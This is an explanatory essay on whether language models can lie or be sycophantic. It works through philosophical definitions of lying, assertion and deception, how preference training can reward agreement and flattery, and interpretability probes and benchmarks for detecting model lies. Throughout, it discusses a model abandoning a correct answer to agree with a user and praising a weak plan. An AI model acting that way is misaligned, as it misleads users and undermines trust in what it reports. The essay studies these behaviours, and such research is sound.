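# Can language models lie or flatter, and does users' experience settle it?

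## What do lying and sycophancy require of a speaker?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that have processed very large amounts of text and generate replies to what a user types. Users often complain that a chatbot lied to them or flatters them, and researchers study some of the same behaviour under the technical terms "deception" and "sycophancy". In ordinary English, though, lying and flattery require a mind, because a liar says something other than what they believe and a flatterer praises someone to get something. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model has beliefs or aims, so a user can describe a chatbot's output accurately and still be wrong to call it a lie.

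Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model correctly answers Canberra. This is a neutral-prompt answer because nothing in the question favoured a particular reply. Researchers often use such answers as a stand-in for what a model believes. If the user then insists that the capital is Sydney and the model agrees, this is sycophantic agreement, which means endorsing a false claim despite answering correctly when the question is neutral. Now suppose a user submits a weak business plan and the model calls it brilliant. This is sycophantic praise, which means praise beyond what the user or the work merits.

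### The four conditions

No definition of lying is universally accepted. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats roughly this one as traditional: to lie is to make a statement that you believe to be false, to another person, intending that person to believe it true. A travel agent would meet all four conditions if she knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia but told a client that it was Sydney, because she earns a commission on Sydney hotels. Taking the conditions away from this example shows what each one does.

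Lying requires a statement. Someone who keeps quiet while a client books a Sydney hotel for a meeting at the national parliament, which is in Canberra, may deceive him but does not lie. The same is true of an unmarried person who wears a wedding ring. The statement can be in any medium, including Morse code, a nod or text on a screen. Even this condition may be hard for a chatbot to meet, because a commonly accepted account of stating, from the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, requires belief and intention. The speaker must believe that the words have a standard use in the language and intend the hearer to take them in that use.

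Now suppose the agent herself thinks the capital is Sydney. She is mistaken but not lying, because the untruthfulness condition concerns whether speakers believe what they say, not whether it is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation invents a hiding place for his comrade in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner's statement was true, but on the traditional definition he lied. So the falsity of "Sydney" cannot settle the Canberra case. Whether the model met the untruthfulness condition depends on whether it took the claim to be false when it agreed.

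The addressee condition requires the speaker to be talking to someone she believes to be a person capable of understanding her. On this view, she cannot lie to a goldfish or a robot. She also cannot lie to an eavesdropper. If two criminals suspect that the FBI is tapping their phone and mention a false pick-up time to mislead the agents, they are deceiving the agents without lying to them. A person can, however, lie to other people through a machine, as when a customer types false answers into a bank's cash machine. Similarly, a company that instructs its chatbot to tell customers something it knows is false is lying to them, regardless of what the chatbot is. Neither of the two cases is like this. For example, nobody at the company wanted a user to be told that the capital was Sydney.

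If lying didn't require intending the hearer to believe the statement, it would include irony, acting and some kinds of politeness. A servant who says "Madam is not at home" to a visitor who understands the formula is not trying to make him believe that the house is empty. The encyclopedia's example of a white lie is a husband who tells his wife that her new dress looks good on her, though he finds it ugly and too tight. He wants her to believe him, so he is lying, even if he does it out of kindness. The business-plan case is similar if the model has an opinion of the plan that differs from what it wrote.

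A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, so whether the user believed the model about Sydney does not affect whether the model lied.

### Lies that fool nobody

Many philosophers now reject the last condition. Their main evidence is the bald-faced lie, an untruth that everyone knows is untrue. In Thomas Carson's example, a student has cheated in an exam, the dean knows it, and the student knows that he knows. She also knows that the dean is afraid of lawsuits and punishes only students who confess, so she tells him, "I didn't cheat." She doesn't expect him to believe her and, on Carson's telling, isn't trying to make him. Most people would still say that she lied. In Roy Sorensen's example, an official minder in Iraq assured a Western journalist that everything Saddam Hussein had done or would do was good, when both knew that the minder was lying.

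If these are lies, something other than an intention to deceive has to separate lying from joking and acting. Carson proposes that the liar warrants what she says, meaning that she guarantees, at least implicitly, that it is true. For Sorensen, lying is just asserting what you do not believe. In *What is Lying?*, Fallis (2009) appeals to the conversational norm "Do not say what you believe to be false" and argues that you lie if you break it while believing that it is in force. He later revised this definition because it seemed to count irony as lying. All three proposals rely on assertion or something close to it, a speech act that presents a claim as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, reports growing agreement that lying does not require an intention to deceive, but does require taking responsibility for the truth of what one says.

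Some defenders of the traditional definition reply that the student and the minder aren't lying because they aren't asserting anything. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023), in *Don't be deceived*, object that a frightened witness who denies on oath what the whole courtroom knows would then have asserted nothing, and it becomes unclear how a court could convict him of perjury. They suggest instead that bald-faced liars do intend to deceive an institution, such as the court or the secret police, rather than any individual in the room. This would save the definition, but it requires that a court can be deceived when every person in it knows the truth, which is a strange thing to say of something without a mind of its own.

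Ordinary speakers' judgments don't settle the dispute either. Arico and Fallis, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, describe an older experiment by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who asked people to rate short stories from 1 (very sure it is not a lie) to 7 (very sure it is). When a speaker said something false, believed it was false and meant to deceive, the statement scored 6.96. Without the intention to deceive, the score fell to 4.70, still on the "lie" side of the midpoint. Without the belief that the statement was false, it fell to 3.48, on the "not a lie" side. This seems to support dropping the intention to deceive from the definition of lying. But Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska point to a later study in which participants judged all the bald-faced lies to be both lies and deceptive, so they may not have seen a counterexample to the traditional definition.

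The ratings do match the philosophers' views on one point, which is that disbelief matters more than the intention to deceive. Every definition above requires some link between what the liar says and what she believes, but philosophers disagree about how strong it must be. Some say that you lie only if you *know* the statement is false. In *Lying*, Marsili gives a counterexample in which two boys each owe 15 liras, remember putting 20 in a pocket, and claim not to have the money on them. One boy's pocket has a hole, and some of his coins have fallen out. He no longer knows that his claim is false (it may even be true), yet he seems to be lying just as much as the other boy.

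Others would weaken the requirement that a liar believe the statement is false. On one version of Carson's definition, it is enough that the speaker does not believe it is true. This covers people who are merely unsure, but it also counts as lying what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true, and several philosophers think that goes too far. A speaker with no beliefs would also fail to believe everything it asserted, so unless the definition also required falsity, naming Canberra as Australia's capital would be as much a lie as naming Sydney. Marsili's preferred wording avoids this by requiring the liar to be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. That still requires a state of mind, though one that comes in degrees. Dropping the intention to deceive therefore supports the claim that chatbots lie less than one might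 hope, because it leaves the belief requirement in place and adds a requirement that the speaker be answerable for what it says.

### Misleading, deceiving and being wrong

Complaints about chatbots tend to confuse lying with related acts, such as misleading. Philosophers distinguish the two, and define misleading as conveying a falsehood by saying something true. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. Ordinary usage is looser. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2022), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, gave 400 people fourteen stories in which a speaker only implied something she believed to be false, and the participants judged ten of the fourteen to be lies. They were more likely to call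 it lying when the speaker seemed more committed to the implied claim. A user who says "it lied" may well mean what a philosopher would call misleading.

Deceiving is broader than lying because it doesn't require a statement. A packed suitcase by the door can deceive someone into thinking you are about to leave. It is also narrower, because you have not deceived anyone until somebody holds a false belief because of you. The dictionary definition requires only that result, so a white wall can deceive when it looks red under a coloured lamp. The traditional philosophical definition adds that the deceiver must cause the false belief intentionally and must know or believe that it is false. Some philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan, allow deception without intent. Biologists and others also use a separate notion, functional deception, for signals that mislead because misleading serves some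 function.

The Canberra case is slightly awkward for all of these definitions, because the user already believed the capital was Sydney, so the model's agreement created no new false belief. Carson amends the traditional definition to cover a deceiver who causes someone to *persist* in a false belief. This fits the case, because the user had just read the right answer and might have changed their mind if the model had stood by it. Another of his amendments bears on models that may have no view of the matter. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. He never believed the bridge was unsafe, but he did set out to convince her that it was safe.

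A speaker makes an honest error when she says something false that she believes. Calling a chatbot's false statement an honest error therefore assumes that the chatbot has beliefs, which makes this verdict less cautious than it can look. The Canberra case would also be hard to classify if the speaker were human. Someone who says "Canberra" and then gives way to an insistent friend may be lying to keep the peace, or she may have started to doubt herself. Her first answer shows what she thought before the friend objected, but she could have changed her mind since.

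### Sycophancy

A sycophant is a particular kind of flatterer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026), which develops a questionnaire about chatbots, collects definitions from five online dictionaries. The fullest, from Oxford Learner's Dictionaries, describes behaviour that praises important or powerful people too much and insincerely, especially to get something from them. The relevant elements are that the praise (or, by an easy extension, the agreement) is excessive, insincere and given for gain.

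The dictionaries differ in how much weight they give these elements. All five mention self-seeking or advantage, though Cambridge qualifies it with "usually" and Dictionary.com offers "servile" as an alternative. Only Cambridge and Oxford Learner's state that the praise is insincere. The other three imply it, if at all, through the word "flattery". Four of the five also describe the flattered person as rich, powerful or important, and most people who type a business plan into a chatbot would not describe themselves that way.

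The three elements of sycophancy are excessive praise, insincerity and the hope of gain. A grandmother who sincerely thinks her grandson's feeble plan is brilliant overpraises it, but she is no sycophant. A friend who privately thinks it feeble and praises it to cheer him up is insincere, but she wants nothing for herself. A junior employee who tells the boss that the boss's plan is brilliant, thinks it is rubbish and hopes for a promotion meets all three conditions. With a model, only the excess can be checked fairly directly, by comparing the model's praise with what competent readers think of the plan, or with the model's own verdict when the prompt doesn't reveal whose plan it is. Insincerity requires the model to have an opinion that its praise contradicts, and gain requires it to want something.

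Researchers who study models have mostly kept the first element and dropped the other two. Rehani and colleagues cite a popular definition of sycophancy as a model's tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. That definition leaves out what the model thinks or hopes to get. They also removed items about whether the chatbot seemed sincere from their own questionnaire, because these related inconsistently to the other items. They kept an item about whether it "prioritized getting in A's good graces" (A being the user), but that item measures how the chatbot came across to a reader, not whether it had a motive.

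### What a language model is

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

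In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. The training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. After "The capital of Australia is", the trained model gives "Canberra" a high probability, because that is the usual answer in the text it learned from. After half a page of dialogue in which a confident character has been getting his geography wrong, it may well favour "Sydney". A high probability for a word is therefore not the same as confidence in a claim, because the probabilities describe how text tends to continue and match the truth only to the extent that the text does.

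A model at this stage continues documents and is not much use for answering questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies and then, commonly, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences. Developers then adjust the language model so its answers get higher predicted scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the version they started with. Many developers also use other signals, such as automatic checks on mathematics and code.

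RLHF rewards whatever raters like, which often includes accuracy. If raters also tend to give higher scores to answers that agree with them or praise their work, training will push the model towards agreement and praise, even if no one planned it. Neither stage of training is designed to give the model beliefs or intentions, but something that functions like a belief or an intention could still have developed along the way. Much of the disagreement about models is over whether this has happened.

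The table sets out the conditions for each word and marks the ones in dispute for language models.

| Word | Condition | Disputed for language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The speaker makes a statement | Partly: the sentence is there, but stating may itself take belief and intention |
| | The speaker believes the statement false, or at least leans that way | Yes |
| | The speaker addresses someone it takes to be a person who can understand | Partly: the user is such a person, but the model may take nobody to be anything |
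| | The speaker intends the addressee to believe the statement (traditional definition) | Yes |
| | The speaker asserts the statement and is answerable for it (Carson, Sorensen and Fallis, in different versions) | Yes |
| Misleading, as opposed to lying | The speaker says something true in order to convey something false | Yes, as to the purpose |
| Deception | Someone acquires or keeps a false belief as a result | No: one can check what the user believes |
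| | The deceiver causes this intentionally, knowing or believing that the belief is false (traditional definition) | Yes |
| Honest error | The speaker says something false and believes it true | Yes, as to the belief |
| Sycophancy, ordinary sense | The praise or agreement is excessive | No, though people may disagree about what a given plan merits |
| | It is insincere | Yes |
| | Its aim is gain | Yes |
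| Sycophancy, in AI research | The model agrees or praises beyond what is warranted | No |

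## Can a chatbot assert anything?

When the model in the Canberra case changed its answer, it produced a sentence such as "You're right, the capital is Sydney", but it doesn't follow that anyone asserted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as claiming that something is the case. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. She understands the words but isn't telling anyone about Chad. Ants whose tracks happened to spell out the same sentence in sand would not even be saying it. If chatbots produce sentences only in one of these ways, they cannot lie, whatever they may believe.

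### Function and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they serve to tell people how things are. The people it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

If an assertion must have the function of informing people, a model that has had only the first stage of training can't make one, because its outputs serve only to continue a text in a probable way. If developers then train the model to give correct answers, or answers that its sources support, its outputs may come to have that function.

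The sanction condition is harder for a chatbot to meet. As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. The travel agent who sends clients to Sydney meets all three requirements, because clients compare notes, she knows they do, and she loses business when they stop believing her. A chatbot's users can also keep track of how often it is right, and human ratings during RLHF shape what it says later, which might count as sensitivity to its credibility. But Butlin and Viebahn hold that losing credibility cannot be bad for a chatbot because it has no interests. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

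They defend this condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, yet it seems wrong to say that they are sanctioning it or that its readings are assertions. This shows that responding to feedback isn't enough for assertion. It is less clear that the thermometer fails to assert because it lacks interests. Williams and Bayne reply that it also cannot understand, explain or defend a reading. They think it is not so obvious that a thermometer that could do all three would still fail to make assertions.

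In the Canberra case, the user may trust the model less afterwards, but on this view the model loses nothing, so it asserted neither "Canberra" nor "Sydney". The sentence about Sydney may also fail the function requirement, because if raters rewarded agreement during training, it may be there to please the user rather than to inform them. Butlin and Viebahn had older systems in mind, including Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. Newer models answer factual questions far more reliably, which helps them meet the function requirement, but they still have nothing to lose if users trust them less.

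### Between asserting and not asserting

Williams and Bayne think that flatly denying that chatbots can assert anything leaves too much unexplained. Chatbots are useful largely because they are informative. They also seem to do different things with words, such as asking, warning, recommending and telling stories. Users object when a chatbot invents a court case in reply to a legal question, but not when it invents one for a short story, and the objection makes sense only if the chatbot presented the case as fact. We also expect people who assert things to give reasons, answer challenges, avoid immediately contradicting themselves and withdraw claims that turn out to be unsupported, and advanced chatbots do all of this fairly well.

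Four objections to the view that chatbots can make assertions are that chatbots do not understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, cannot represent what their listeners think, and do not stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. Some of these objections assume a demanding standard. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, a speaker intends the hearer to believe something, to recognise this intention, and to hold the belief partly because of that recognition. Williams and Bayne point out that even ordinary adult conversation may not meet this standard.

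They therefore face a dilemma, because the cases for and against chatbot assertion both look strong. They propose a middle category, proto-assertion, which they take from child development. Asked what she did today, a toddler says "zoo!" She has some grasp of the word and some sense that she is answering a question, but probably not everything that philosophers require for assertion. She is on her way to asserting, as a child taking a few hesitant steps is on her way to walking. On this view, chatbots also have some features of an asserter, or have them to a limited degree, but in a different mix from toddlers. For example, they may grasp many concepts better than a young child does.

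The next section covers whether models have beliefs. As for intentions, Williams and Bayne cite experiments on "function vectors", which are internal states that seem to represent a task, such as translating English into Spanish. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by intervening on the state. Such a state is a bit like an intention because it guides what the model does, but it is very different from intending that a particular user believe something about Australia.

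The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anyone can perform a speech act "in part, or to some degree". Williams and Bayne answer that children acquire the abilities behind assertion bit by bit, so it would be strange if they became able to assert at a single moment. This seems right about the ability, but it helps less with a particular sentence, because someone who asks whether the model lied about Sydney wants a yes-or-no answer.

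The evidence from behaviour is also weak in the Canberra case. The model dropped a correct answer without being given a reason to, and contradicted itself within two turns. That isn't decisive, since people who want to avoid an argument do the same. A half-formed ability to assert doesn't clearly rule out lying either. Most parents would say that a three-year-old who has eaten some cake and denies it is fibbing, regardless of how well he grasps the norms of assertion. So if the model's reply was a proto-assertion, it could still have been something like a lie, provided the model also had something like a contrary belief.

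### Giving one's word

An airport announcement gives passengers the same information whether an employee or a computer makes it. Defenders of machine assertion ask why only the employee's announcement should count as an assertion. They can even accept the term "quasi-assertion" for the computer's version, as long as quasi-assertion passes on information in fundamentally the same way as assertion. Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that language models do not pass on information in fundamentally the same way, because people who assert something give their word and a model cannot.

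He argues that to assert, you must be able to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, where speakers cooperate. Cooperating requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. He holds that present-day models are incapable of such respect, so they cannot cooperate and therefore cannot assert.

Almotahari argues on moral grounds that models do not have discursive respect for their users. When the success of a joint project depends on cooperation and one partner respects the other, the other ought to return that respect, or else is sponging. So if models had discursive respect for their users, users would owe them respect in return, and Almotahari maintains that users do not owe models this.

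The argument can also be reversed. Someone impressed by how well a model works out what users want to know might conclude that users do owe it something. Or they might say that a model can have a lesser kind of respect, which keeps its replies accurate and relevant without making anyone owe it anything. Almotahari rejects this second option because he thinks that creating such a debt is essential to discursive respect. His conclusion then depends on whether models have moral standing, which is at least as hard to settle as whether they assert.

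The argument still allows for human lying, because it requires only the ability to cooperate, which liars have but don't use. A friend who agrees that Australia's capital is Sydney could have got the answer right for you and chose not to, so she has let you down. On Almotahari's view, the model never gave its word, so it has not let you down in this way. He also says that his use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology, and that others may apply the word to a wider range of declarative speech. On that wider use, his argument does not show that chatbots assert nothing.

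### Make-believe and role play

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless. He draws on three families of theories about where meaning comes from. In the first, a word refers to a thing because its user stands in the right causal or social relation to earlier uses of the word. In the second, an utterance gets its meaning from what the speaker intends to communicate. In the third, speakers must follow conventions, which they can do only if they could have done otherwise. According to Mallory, existing chatbots meet none of these conditions.

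If you ask the voice assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hear "Ouagadougou", you have learned something. Mallory explains this with Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which real objects are props that guide what people imagine, as a doll prompts children to imagine a baby. People can also learn about the real world from props. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you can picture Italy as a boot and learn where Crotone is. In the same way, a user treats a chatbot's text as the speech of a fictional character and can learn facts from it.

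Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it. Weizenbaum called this delusional thinking. Mallory thinks it's more likely that she was imagining a therapist while knowing there wasn't one.

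On this account, a character in a game told the user that the capital was Sydney, and outside the game nobody said anything. The model's reply is then rather like a misprint on a map, which can mislead you without being a lie. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. A user who complains afterwards of having been lied to is also harder to explain, since children who pretend that the floor is lava don't complain of burns. Either this user is still speaking within the game or they were never playing it, and Mallory does accept that some people are deluded about chatbots.

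In Mallory's account the user pretends, whereas Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model itself as playing a part. A hidden text at the start of the conversation typically describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as such a character plausibly would. Shanahan and his colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. A model asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions doesn't pick one unless it can make a private note. It only keeps its answers consistent with one another, so it will sometimes reveal a different object if the user regenerates its final reply.

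Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions in a literal sense, so it can neither deceive deliberately nor make an honest mistake. It can, however, play a character who does either. They suggest comparing its answers to tell which character it is playing, or whether it is just making things up. Regenerated answers will vary widely if the model is making things up, but stay much the same if it is playing an honest character with wrong information. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

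The model in the Canberra case also gave different answers in different contexts, saying "Canberra" in reply to a neutral question and "Sydney" to an insistent user. But a character who sincerely lost confidence when contradicted would have done the same, so the test cannot distinguish such a loss of confidence from flattery.

Even a clear result would be about the character the model plays. A model that plays a liar might not be lying to the user, just as an actor who plays Iago doesn't lie to the audience. But a theatre audience knows it is watching a play, while someone who asks a chatbot about Australia wants to know about Australia. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that role play would be little consolation to a user tricked into sending real money. Their account is also about models before RLHF. They say it is unclear how such training affects the role-play metaphor, and that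 the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. Developers now train their products heavily towards one particular assistant, and the more they succeed, the less meaningful it is to say that only the character lied.

### The company as speaker

If neither the model nor its character is really speaking, perhaps the company is. Philip Nickel proposed this idea, known as proxy assertion, in 2013. He compares a speaking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for flour. When she asks for it, the request is her father's. The idea is most convincing where an organisation has endorsed a system's outputs in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines.

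A general-purpose chatbot is different because nobody at the company composed or approved the reply about Sydney. Butlin and Viebahn also distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a prepared script only relays another's words. A spokesperson who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and needs the same abilities as any other speaker. The model had no script, and treating it as a spokesperson means assuming that it can assert, an assumption the proxy view was meant to avoid.

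The Canberra case raises another problem. The company's staff presumably know that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If the company asserted through the model that the capital was Sydney, it asserted something it did not believe, which is a lie on Sorensen's definition. The company could then be lying to thousands of users at once without any of its staff knowing that it had asserted anything.

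Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a company cannot take over every commitment a conversation creates. If you tell a friend that the bank opens on Sundays, you are answerable to that friend in particular, who can demand an explanation if it is shut. Löhr imagines an advanced version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. If you order chocolate through it and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But if it says the sun is shining when it isn't, or says it will turn on the oven at six and doesn't, Amazon hasn't let you down, because the device isn't defective and Amazon told you it was still learning when you bought it. It seems that no other person has let you down either. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

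His example relies heavily on a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Most chatbots' parameters stay fixed during use, and a company can test before release how easily a model gives way to an insistent user. The company is therefore responsible for the model's tendency to give way, but it isn't obvious that the company told this user the capital was Sydney. A German court recently held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's statements, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). But legal liability doesn't obviously make a business the speaker either, since a business can be liable for a claim it never asserted.

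Löhr thinks we can either deny that chatbots really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do, or broaden the notion of responsibility so that it applies to them. He prefers to broaden it. Chatbots might then satisfy definitions of lying that require the speaker to be answerable, but only because people had decided to hold them answerable. That decision could not give a chatbot a belief for its words to contradict.

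### Lying and flattery without assertion

Three of these views rule out lying by the chatbot itself. On Mallory's view, it makes no statements. On the role-play view, it has no beliefs for its words to contradict, though the character it plays can lie within the performance. On the proxy view, the speaker is the company, which may lie. Butlin and Viebahn's argument rules out only lies as Carson, Sorensen and Fallis define them, and Almotahari's does the same if those definitions use "assertion" in his sense. The traditional definition requires a statement rather than an assertion. On Chisholm and Feehan's account, making a statement takes certain beliefs and intentions, but the speaker doesn't need to have anything to lose or to care about the hearer. A system with the right beliefs and intentions could therefore lie in the traditional sense even if it could not assert. The proto-assertion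 view leaves open whether a chatbot can lie on either kind of definition.

The argument that chatbots can't lie because they can't assert anything is also less reassuring than it sounds, since it implies that they can't be honest either. A model that can't assert that Australia's capital is Sydney can't assert that it is Canberra either.

Flattery may not need assertion. People can flatter a boss by laughing too long at his jokes or exclaiming "What a brilliant plan!" A model could flatter whoever wrote the weak business plan without assessing the plan, by cheerfully drafting the launch announcement and never mentioning that nobody would buy the product. So showing that chatbots cannot assert would not show that they cannot be sycophantic. Some of the reasons for thinking they cannot assert do apply to flattery, though. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that a chatbot has no interests, it has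 nothing to gain from praising anyone, and if Shanahan and colleagues are right that it has no beliefs, its praise cannot be insincere. But AI researchers' definition of sycophancy requires neither gain nor insincerity, and they could still call replies sycophantic even if Mallory were right that the replies mean nothing.

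## Does a language model have beliefs it could speak against?

Every definition of lying above requires some gap between what speakers say and what they believe. So the model that agreed about Sydney could have lied only if it believed something else, such as that the capital is Canberra. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if assuming so predicts its behaviour well, a view the next section covers. Others hold that a belief is a state inside the system that represents the world as being a certain way and helps guide what the system does. On their view, you have to look inside a model to find out whether it believes anything.

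There is also a practical reason to look inside a model. You can find out which city a person thinks is more likely to be Australia's capital by offering her a choice between a dollar if it is Canberra and a dollar if it is Sydney. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work with a language model, because you can't pay it and it might not care about money if you could. But researchers with full access to a model can read every number it computes, alter any of them, and rerun the conversation from the same starting state, which nobody can do with a brain.

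### How a probe works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal activity, and revises the list through many layers of computation. To build a probe for truth, researchers feed the model many sentences they already know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and record the activity at a chosen layer. They then train a small classifier to predict from these numbers alone whether each sentence is true, and test it on new sentences. If it does much better than chance, the model's activity carries information that correlates with truth.

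That doesn't show that the model uses the information. An experiment with the board game Othello illustrates the problem and a way round it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. They then trained probes to work out from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a probe might manage this even if the model had no representation of the board. The activity might merely preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to reconstruct the board from it.

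So Li's team edited the model's activity to correspond to a different board, and its predictions changed to match. This is much better evidence that the model was using the representation. Other researchers have since argued that it works out its next move from the board using a large patchwork of narrow rules. Even if they are right, the model still seems to depend on a record of the board.

### Four requirements

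Truth is harder to probe for than the colour of a square, because true sentences tend to share other features too. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for counting an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state should usually be right on topics where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well, and mostly false ones wouldn't. The test should use questions with settled answers, such as the capital of Australia, rather than claims like "Humans have free will", which nobody can mark as right or wrong. But settled truths are also mostly easy to check online and widely believed, so a probe could score highly by detecting either of those properties instead of truth.

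In an earlier case, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported probes that distinguished true from false sentences with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test sentences contained no negations, and added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve, even when they also trained the probes on other negated sentences, so the probes had not been detecting truth.

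The coherence requirement is meant to catch such failures. If a state marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it should mark the negation as false and a reworded version as true. It should also mark "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Paris is in France" as true if it marks "Paris is in France" as true. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer shouldn't be confident both that it does and that it doesn't. Burns and colleagues (2022) built a probing method largely on this idea, but it also proved fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations. They think the problem is that too many things are coherent. For example, a state that tracked what most Westerners believe would meet the requirement nearly as well as one that tracked the truth.

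Uniformity means that one way of reading the model's state should work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works for plants or arithmetic. This is partly for researchers' convenience, because a probe is most useful on questions they can't already answer. The evidence so far counts somewhat against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the pattern separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Such a model might still track the truth in different ways for different kinds of statements, but it would have no single state that a probe could read as its belief.

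Finally, the model must use the state as a believer would use a belief. Suppose someone asks what to take out in the rain, and the model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper. If researchers edit its activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the state was probably functioning as a belief. It's difficult to say in general how a model would use a belief, though, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would say opposite things.

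A model's internal state can do well on one requirement for belief and badly on another. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers located a part of a model that mattered for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and retrained it to produce "Rome". The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as someone who believed it was there would. But given "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. The edited state guided what the model said in some contexts, but it wasn't coherent enough to be much like a person's belief about where the tower is.

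A state that met all four requirements could settle the Canberra case. If it still marked "the capital is Sydney" as false while the model agreed with the user, the model was speaking against its belief. If it now marked the sentence as true, the model had changed its mind. Behaviour alone can't easily separate these, because the reply is the same. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time, and allow that a model may revise them within a conversation.

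### Newer lie detectors

A probe can be used this way only if it still works when the model says something false, and researchers have recently tested for this more directly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes training a separate probe for each of four models on transcripts from a dataset called Liars' Bench. A reply counts as a lie if someone had instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it gets right under a neutral prompt. Labelling replies this way treats the neutral-prompt answer as the model's belief, which is the assumption in dispute. A probe trained on these labels might also learn to detect the instruction to deceive, which was absent in the Canberra case. The researchers also test their probes on other kinds of lie to see whether they detect lying in general.

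*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes were unreliable, particularly at telling true from false answers by the same character. This matters for the role-play account of chatbots, because a probe that reliably marked a conspiracy theorist's claims as false while the model played the part would suggest that the model had a view of its own behind the character. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have no such view or the probes may be failing to detect it.

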